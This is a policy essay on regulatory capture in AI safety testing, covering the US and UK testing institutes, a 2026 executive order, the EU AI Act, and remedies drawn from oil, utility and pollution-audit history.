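Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart had a similar name until 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match the president's term for AI.

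### Money, staff and legal powers

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic spends $10 million on compute in a little over two hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the centre's whole budget would rent about 570 chips for a year, leaving nothing for salaries.

The British AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, so it can run large experiments without asking a company for chips. It still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, because Parliament has given it no power to demand access.

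The American centre, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, also works through voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's official mandate, which is to test models, serve as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The old Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict, but the centre doesn't collect billions of dollars from the companies it examines.

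OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the centre in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let testers see what a model could do if someone bypassed them.

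The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since held both jobs.

### The June 2026 order

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. The White House responded by drafting an executive order. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, the first draft called for up to 90 days of government access to such models before release, while technology companies wanted 14.

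Trump was due to sign a version of the order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. He said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, PBS reported. According to reports noted in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), David Sacks and other technology leaders had called Trump beforehand. On 2 June he signed a narrower order with a limit of 30 days.

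The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed several agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies, and may then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations such as critical infrastructure operators that get early access so they can strengthen their defences.

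All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The 30 days are also a maximum. A developer that planned to give partners a model on 1 March would comply with the order if it gave officials access on 1 February, on 22 February or not at all. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers to share safety test results, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

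The cut from 90 days to 30 shows some signs of corrosive capture. Companies wanted a shorter period, industry figures reportedly called the president, and the companies got a shorter period. But Trump had opposed new AI rules for years, the companies didn't get the 14 days they had asked for, and nobody has established publicly how long testers need.

The agencies finished the detailed framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to produce key papers, according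 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Testers have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could use the questions to train their models to pass, and attackers could learn from them. That reason applies less well to the framework, which isn't classified. Three of the companies it covers have seen a draft, but the public can't check whether the companies asked for changes.

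The NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It recommends assessments by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. It also calls for NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model could be valuable to a company.

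### One test, from agreement to publication

In 2024 NIST published joint pre-release tests by the American and British institutes, including one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had signed its agreement with the American institute that August and released the model in October. The institutes published their results in November.

The developer decides which version the testers get, since outsiders don't know what else it has built. It may also keep changing the model after handing over a copy. Testers can use a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, but not to check whether the public version's safeguards work. For that, they need something close to the final product, which may be ready only days before release.

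Developers rarely let anyone copy a model, so testers usually send their questions to one running on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can limit how many questions testers ask and how quickly. It could also see what they are testing, unless its agreement with them prevents this.

The amount of computing used in a test affects its result. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, testers have a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in 10 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 100. But if each attempt costs $200, making 100 attempts at each of 100 attacks would cost $2 million, a fifth of the American centre's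 annual budget. A developer could remove this cost by supplying the computing for free, but the centre would then depend on the developer for computing as well.

Under these agreements, the developer normally sees the results before the public does. It can then fix dangerous faults and correct errors, but it can also argue for softer wording. After the Claude test, the American institute still published its finding that testers got past the model's safeguards with most of the publicly known methods they tried.

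By 2026 the government had become the bigger obstacle to publication. In June the administration told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). Politicians from both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to allow publication where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complained that the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (*Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

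The centre still publishes some of its work. Its website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Khanna (2026), the representative who sent the Democrats' letter, also quoted a joint British and American evaluation in which the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

American testers cannot delay a release they object to, and their findings matter only if a more powerful official acts on them. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the company withdrew it under the Commerce Department's June licensing order, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the centre's role in the decision as peripheral. The outcome depended more on a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. The centre also had little part in the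 government's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In August, five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced AI models. They complained that the current approach created uncertainty for companies and national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

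### Too much information or too little

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the American law professor Wendy Wagner described another way for companies to gain control, which she called "information capture". They influence a rule through the volume and complexity of the material they submit. When a federal agency proposes a rule, a company can send thousands of pages of comments. The agency has to consider them, and a court may overturn the rule if the agency ignores an important objection.

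Suppose four analysts have 20 working days to review a developer's safety documents. If each can read 50 technical pages a day, together they can read 4,000. If the developer discloses everything in 20,000 pages, the analysts will probably rely on its summary to choose which fifth to read. A smaller campaign group may give up because it lacks the resources to respond to so much material.

A company can also gain control by sending too little information. If the developer sends a 20-page summary and no test data, the analysts can't check its conclusions. Wagner wrote about excess information, while Laffont and Tirole's model is closer to this problem of shortage. AI testers are more likely to face a shortage, since no law requires developers to send them anything.

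Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in public comments to American agencies (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, November 2026). They started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, issued by 10 agencies. Removing short comments, duplicates and unreadable files left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. On a sample they had labelled by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations.

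Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. In a comment of average length, a business cited about four sources, while a university or a civil society group cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited laws and court decisions at more than three times the businesses' rate.

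More than half of the organisations in one part of the analysis cited their own work at least once. Thirty-eight of them produced 55% of all self-citations, and 10 of the 38 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone give the industry control through information. But their evidence doesn't fully settle Wagner's question, because she was concerned about volume and they compared comments of equal length. They also left out attached reports, where a company might put most of its technical material. Their business category includes every kind of company, so a frontier developer could behave very differently from the average.

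The study also doesn't measure whether the comments changed anything. Many of the requests never led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's work on 854 other federal rules, which found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. A company that wants to influence an AI agency may do better through a private meeting or a testing agreement, neither of which appears in a public file.

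### People who have worked on both sides

Staff have moved between AI companies and these two bodies in both directions. Paul Christiano, who ran the American institute's safety work from 2024, had led a research team at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI.

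These moves are public, and De Chiara and Schwarz expect a company to use that visibility to show current officials that it rewards leniency. But nobody has shown that any of these people softened a test. Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and most of them learned at a frontier developer. A ban on hiring them would leave government testers without the expertise they need, like the official who approved BP's cement plug without training on the equipment involved.

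A background at an AI company can also get an official fired. The director the administration fired in April was a former Anthropic researcher, according to news reports that Khanna's letter cites. Anthropic was in conflict with the administration over AI policy, so the episode would be hard to present as the company gaining influence.

### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Act gives its AI Office, part of the European Commission, powers that the American and British testers lack. The office can demand documents about a general-purpose AI model sold in the EU, require access to the model, including its source code, and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with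 $65 billion in revenue, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53.

Developers' duties under this part of the act began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, so it should cover many models that fall below theirs. But the AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so an American tester with a good voluntary agreement may see a new model sooner than a European official with the power to ban it.

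Developers also helped shape the code of practice, which explains how they can comply. Independent experts led the drafting, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. The main developers had separate workshops with the experts, and campaigners objected to this privileged access. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks developers had to assess. The final version, in July 2025, left it off the compulsory list.

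The code still goes further than the drilling standards that the oil industry wrote for itself. Signatories usually have to let independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, but not if they can't find a qualified evaluator or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act and show in some other way that it complies.

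Industry had more success in delaying another part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as choosing among job applicants. These were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed waiting until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. In 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay.

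The sequence fits corrosive capture, but the Commission had another reason for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The delay left the AI Office's legal powers over frontier developers in place, but the office still faces a shortage of expertise because it has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies and the British institute.

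### Cooperation or capture?

Voluntary access has advantages. Britain had testers examining frontier models within months of setting up its institute, while the EU needed years to pass a law and begin enforcing it. Developers may also share more with a tester that can't fine them, since a company that expects a penalty for each fault will ask its lawyers before handing over a version of its model without safeguards.

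The testers have also published results that are unflattering to the companies. In December 2025 the British institute reported that its experts had broken the safeguards of every system they had tested. It also reported that safeguards had improved. The experts took about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting answers about biological weapons from one model, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The public can have more confidence in the reported improvement because the institute also disclosed that it had broken every system's safeguards.

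A company can benefit from a tester that has no power over it, because "tested by the government" sounds reassuring even if the company could have ignored the results. ABC News reported that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want better testing, since it also asked Congress for compulsory evaluations. It would look less sincere if it later cited the centre's voluntary tests as a reason not to require evaluations by law.

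So far, the American centre's weakness looks more like political control than capture by the companies it tests. The administration fired its director and restricted its reports. Two former officials quoted by ABC News said it also asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this will give the centre more influence and perhaps a larger budget, while others fear that officials will tone down findings to please the technology industry. Secrecy makes it hard to tell which of these could be happening.

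The agreements would be the most useful evidence, particularly any clause that lets a company delay a report or end access. Drafts would also help, by showing what changed after the company commented. A tester that corrects a mistake or removes instructions for an attack in response to those comments is doing its job properly. But if a finding that a model's safeguards had failed disappeared after the company complained, and the testers still believed it was true, that would come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

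A record of access over time would show whether companies punish criticism. Suppose a developer gives testers four weeks with each of its first three models, but only five days with the fourth after they publish a damaging report on the third. One short test might have an innocent explanation, such as a rushed release. If developers shortened access after most critical reports but rarely after favourable ones, and the testers' later reports became milder, it would be much harder to call the arrangement cooperation.

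## Which safeguards worked and whether they would fit compute

A record of testers' access to AI models could help expose capture but would not prevent it. Governments have tried stronger remedies in older industries, with mixed results.

| Safeguard | What it changed | How long it held | What weakened or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up of Standard Oil, 1911 | Split one company into 34 and made several pipelines independent | Two large successors merged in 1931 | Shared owners at first, then mergers |
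| Break-up of utility holding companies, 1935 | Cut registered holding companies from 216 to 18 by 1958 | 70 years | Repeal by Congress |
| Common-carrier duty for oil pipelines, 1906 | Gave outside producers a right to ship oil | Still law | Huge minimum shipments, and high rates that owners got back as dividends |
| Separation of offshore leasing from safety, 2010–2011 | Gave safety inspectors their own bureau | About 15 years | An interior secretary's order |
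| Transfer of British offshore safety, 1991 | Moved safety out of the energy department | Still in place | Nothing so far |
| Norway's oil fund, 1990 | Separated yearly spending from yearly oil income | Still in place | Nothing so far |
| Venezuela's oil fund, 1998 | Saved about $7 billion by 2001 | About five years | A government that changed the rules and spent the money |
| Disclosure of oil and mining payments, from 2002 | Produced much information but little clear improvement in government | Still running | Weak power over members that stop cooperating |
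| Criminal enforcement in Ohio, from 2020 | Jailed the House speaker and helped bring about a partial repeal | Two convictions stand | A mistrial for the executives, and a possible pardon for the speaker |

A safeguard can last a long time without doing much. The pipeline duty is still law after 120 years, but it let the owners keep their refineries, which gave them a reason to look for ways around it. The utility break-up did not last as long but achieved more, because it limited what companies could own.

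It also matters who can undo a safeguard. Reuniting offshore leasing with safety oversight took only one official's signature, while repealing the utility law took an act of Congress. However, Norway's spending rule has lasted since 2001 even though it is only a guideline.

With so few cases, it is hard to separate a safeguard's effect from everything else going on. Some researchers have measured safeguards more directly.

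### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court had required certain polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. For each audit, an auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

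Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although an audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat for a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

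Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but independent checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the independent ones. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

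Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to it than at factories that had hired it, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts, probably because they risked the harshest penalties. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up over 70% of the regulator's responses to pollution more than ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% of its responses to pollution up to one and a half times the limit.

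Honest reports therefore seem to have worked because the regulator was willing to punish the worst offenders. An equally honest report on an AI model would probably achieve less in the United States, where government testers can't delay a release.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay. They also warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they checked.

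Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now assigns the auditors, so neither factories nor officials can choose them. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, says factories cut air and water pollution by 28%, but the original paper found no significant change in air pollution.

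### Elected commissioners and consumer advocates

Accurate information does little good if the official who receives it doesn't want to act on it. Most American states appoint their utility commissioners, but some elect them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that appointment favours the utilities because voters then judge regulation together with everything else the appointing politician does.

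Suppose 4% of voters work for a utility or own its shares and choose a governor solely on utility regulation, while everyone else votes based on schools and taxes. A candidate who promises to appoint a friendly commissioner gains the 4% and loses hardly anyone. If the commissioner is elected separately, the other 96% can vote based on their electricity bills.

*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley, 2002) briefly summarizes a comparison of 40 states that kept the same system from 1960 to 1997. Households in states with elected commissioners paid around $60 a year less for electricity, at 1992 prices. Those states also had more power interruptions, which may mean their utilities invested less. The two groups of states could also differ in other ways, and many earlier studies had found little difference in prices.

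Elections protect only the consumers who can vote in them, as the Texas oil limits showed. An elected AI commissioner in California might similarly favour the industry, since many frontier developers are based there and most of their users live elsewhere.

Governments can also pay someone to argue against the regulated company. By 2003, 33 states had created public consumer advocates, who can see whatever a utility files with its regulator and bring their own experts to hearings. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied 1,349 reviews of electricity rates between 1980 and 2007. In states with an advocate, commissions allowed utilities a return on equity that was 0.45 percentage points lower, equivalent to a $7.9 million cut in the average utility's operating income. The average advocate's office had a budget of only $1–2 million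 in 2009.

In 2006, Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois utility commission for an 11% return. An expert hired by the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, used a different method and argued for much less. The commission allowed 10.045%, which was lower than its own staff had recommended. A commission can't simply ignore such evidence, because a court may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis.

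Fremeth and colleagues found that advocates also shifted rates in favour of homes relative to businesses, so households gained partly at the expense of businesses as well as utilities. But the advocates' offices have lasted well, and the researchers knew of no state that had abolished one.

An advocate for the public could do similar work on AI, but only if there were a proceeding to join. American testing agreements are private arrangements between an agency and a developer, with no hearing where anyone else can see the evidence or object.

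### Limits on jobs and political money

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) provides the best evidence on limits to taking industry jobs, using payroll data on 22 million federal employees. Some restrictions on what officials can do after leaving government apply only if their base salary exceeds a threshold. The researchers found that unusually many employees earned just below it, apparently to protect their chances of a job outside government. The pattern was strongest in agencies with broad regulatory powers.

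According to the study's estimates, as summarised by the business school Drexel LeBow, removing all the restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient and cut companies' compliance costs by about $340 million a year, while tightening them would reduce the supply of government workers by only 0.14%. That average may be a poor guide to AI, because someone who can evaluate a frontier model has much better-paid alternatives than most officials do.

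The existing restrictions are also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains that they focus on former officials who try to influence the people they used to work with. A former tester could still join a developer and advise it on how the agency makes decisions.

Hiring former officials isn't always evidence of favours. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio found that more than half of 12,869 firms had at least one former official in a top post. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after hiring someone who had left a regulator within the past two years. Emery and Faccio think this is consistent with firms hiring former regulators for their knowledge. But the simpler contracts awarded after these hires were also more likely to be renegotiated at a higher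 cost, which looks more like favouritism.

The repeal of the 1935 utility law ended a ban on political contributions by utility holding companies, which made it possible to test the effect of such limits. From 2006 the companies could give directly in 30 states, while the other 20 still banned corporate contributions. *Power Play* compared the two groups and found that utilities gained significantly from being able to contribute. But Fouirnaies and Fowler found no such benefit for insurance companies when states relaxed their rules. These results support limiting contributions by utilities, but they don't show that the same limits would matter as much in every industry.

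### Where compute differs from oil

A pipeline can work for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years. This weakens any one-time government remedy. The utility break-up took about 20 years, and hyperscalers would replace their chips several times in that period. A public computing centre would also need constant investment to keep its share of the world's capacity.

The same turnover strengthens rules that apply to new purchases, such as conditions on a tax exemption, because owners have to keep buying. It also strengthens the case for savings funds in counties that rely on server taxes.

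Compute has several competing owners, unlike oil refining in Standard Oil's day. A break-up would therefore achieve less, and equal-access rules are less urgent because a developer that one cloud company turns away can try another. Marciniak warns, though, that models that appear to compete may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. Competition also makes disclosure more useful, because a regulator can ask five companies the same question and compare their answers.

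Many developers, including Anthropic, buy compute from their rivals, much as independent oil producers depended on Standard's pipelines. This strengthens the case for equal access and for separating the business of selling compute from that of developing models, but it weakens any safeguard that relies on complaints. A developer may hesitate to testify against a company that decides how many chips it gets next year, so a regulator would have to collect the contracts itself.

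Finally, unlike oil, an AI model can give officials advice. Suppose an agency uses a model to summarise 10,000 public comments on a rule affecting the model's developer. If the summary leaves out an important objection, even unintentionally, officials may never notice. Limits on jobs and gifts wouldn't prevent this, because it can happen without any official favouring the developer.

Gujarat's repeat readings would be more useful. Staff could read a random sample of the original comments and compare summaries from several companies' models. Public compute would also be more useful, because an agency could run an open-weight model on its own machines.

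### Opening or separating the cloud

Korinek and Vipra propose barring AI companies from discriminating between customers, which would regulate them somewhat as the Hepburn Act regulated pipelines. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have also called for non-discrimination rules in AI. Marciniak recommends interoperability, which would make it easier for customers to switch providers. A customer that switches now may have to rebuild its software and security procedures and retrain its staff.

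Enforcement would be fairly cheap. Fifty inspectors at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year. Cloud companies would lose more, because they could no longer reserve scarce chips for a favoured customer or their own laboratory. Equal access would partly close the dependence channel, since a provider couldn't refuse chips to a government tester or a university that had criticised it, but a county would still depend on the provider's taxes.

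The pipeline owners' methods of evasion would also work for cloud companies. A cloud company could offer everyone the same contract, with a minimum of 10,000 chips for three years. At $2 per chip-hour, that minimum would cost $526 million and exclude most customers as effectively as the 100,000-barrel minimum did. Equal prices would still leave Google's rivals at a disadvantage, because whatever Google's laboratory pays its cloud division stays within the company. The duty would also need a rule for deciding who goes first when there aren't enough chips.

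Structural separation, which Narechania and Sitaraman also support, would address the motive for discrimination. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or DeepMind. If the rule covered shareholdings, Microsoft would have to sell its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google their stakes in Anthropic.

Separation could have large drawbacks. A company that designs chips and models together can fit each to the other, and a cloud company that earned nothing from models might build fewer data centres. But separation would weaken the money channel by removing the profits that come from favouritism. It might also split one lobby into two with different interests, though both could still afford plenty of lobbyists.

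### Publicly owned compute

In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would provide researchers with computing, data and software. If all the money went on computing at $2 per chip-hour, it would pay for almost 25,000 chips running continuously for the six years.

The National Science Foundation began with a much smaller pilot in January 2024, which had supported about 400 research teams by the summer of 2025. The pilot relied partly on donations, including $30 million worth from Nvidia and $20 million worth from Microsoft. These donations make it less independent than the term "public programme" suggests, especially for researchers who want to study the donors.

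California's SB 53 calls for a group to design a public cloud called CalCompute and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. That part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it. When the law was enacted, CalCompute was a plan for a data centre and had no chips.

A public cluster of 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. It could run ten tests at once, each using 1,000 chips for a month. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole cluster for almost ten months.

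Such a cluster would partly close the information channel, because officials and universities could check many claims without asking a company for chips. It might also help with the people channel by giving researchers a reason to work outside the frontier developers. But it would not give anyone the right to examine a private model, so it would work best alongside a law that did.

### Paying for regulators and auditors

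Regulators could also charge the companies they oversee. Early drafts of SB 1047, a California bill sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener, would have let a new state division charge developers fees to cover its costs. The European Union already charges the largest online platforms for supervision under a separate law, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A levy on net income would work poorly for AI because developers that made a loss would pay nothing. A 0.05% levy on the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $52 million a year, five times the budget of the American testing centre.

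That money could pay for chips and specialists, which would help with information and staff. But if the regulator's budget rose with the industry's revenue, it would have a reason to want the industry to grow, as the Minerals Management Service did. Legislators could avoid this by setting the budget first and then dividing the bill by share of revenue. If the regulator needed $50 million, a developer with 60% of the covered revenue would pay $30 million, whether or not the industry had grown.

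A levy would not protect a regulator from political pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees, but President Trump still dismissed one of its members.

Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest they found in Gujarat exists wherever companies hire their own auditors. In 2022, the researcher Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed that an independent board oversee AI auditors. Assigning auditors at random would go further, and the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would be a natural place to try it.

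Suppose an audit needs ten specialists for three months, costing $1 million, and $1.4 million of computing. Auditing five developers once a year would cost $12 million, and repeating one audit as a check would add $2.4 million. Those are small amounts for companies of this size, and the arrangement would close much of the information channel.

Finding qualified auditors with no ties to a developer would be harder than paying them. Repeat checks are also easier for pollution, where two people can measure the same pipe and compare numbers, whereas two competent teams might test the same AI model and find different faults. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, which would probably make sense for AI.

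### Would a strong regulator become the prize?

Several of these proposals would give public bodies more power. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks a powerful AI regulator would attract the influence it was supposed to resist. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published before he worked in the Trump White House later that year, he argues that such a regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" for every group that AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies.

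For example, lawyers might persuade the regulator to require a licensed lawyer to review any contract written by AI. This would protect lawyers' incomes in the way Stigler expected, even if AI developers had no influence over the regulator. Ball also doubts that Congress would fund the regulator properly, since the agency that enforces export controls on chips has lacked money despite support from both parties.

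Ball would instead have a government commission license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary for developers. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified model couldn't sue its developer under tort law, the law of wrongful injury. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. California's September 2026 law on independent evaluators is also voluntary.

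Competition could keep the private bodies from becoming slow or needlessly expensive, and a group seeking favours would have to persuade several of them. The commission that licensed them would have narrow powers and could not write general rules. However, victims of fraud or a cyberattack would lose one way of getting compensation. Ball is willing to consider ending the protection for the largest incidents, such as those causing more than $500 million in damage.

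One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient body. Gujarat's factories could choose their auditors, and false reports were common. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

Ball anticipates this problem. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose legal protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that certified careless ones. Ball also suggests limiting how many of a body's staff can come from the industry.

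Whether this would work depends on how likely the commission is to act. Suppose the legal protection is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and a lenient body's requirements cost $20 million less to meet than a strict one's. If choosing the lenient body raises the risk of losing protection by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is $10 million, so the developer still gains $10 million. The strict body is the better choice only if the added risk exceeds 10 points. And if all the large developers had joined the same lenient body, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, so officials who wanted the industry's investment might not dare to do it.

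The commission could stop developers from shopping around by assigning each one to a private body at random, as Gujarat's software assigns auditors. This would reduce the competition Ball wants, because a body couldn't attract developers by being cheaper or faster. The bodies would still compete for licences, and the commission could have one body repeat a sample of another's tests.
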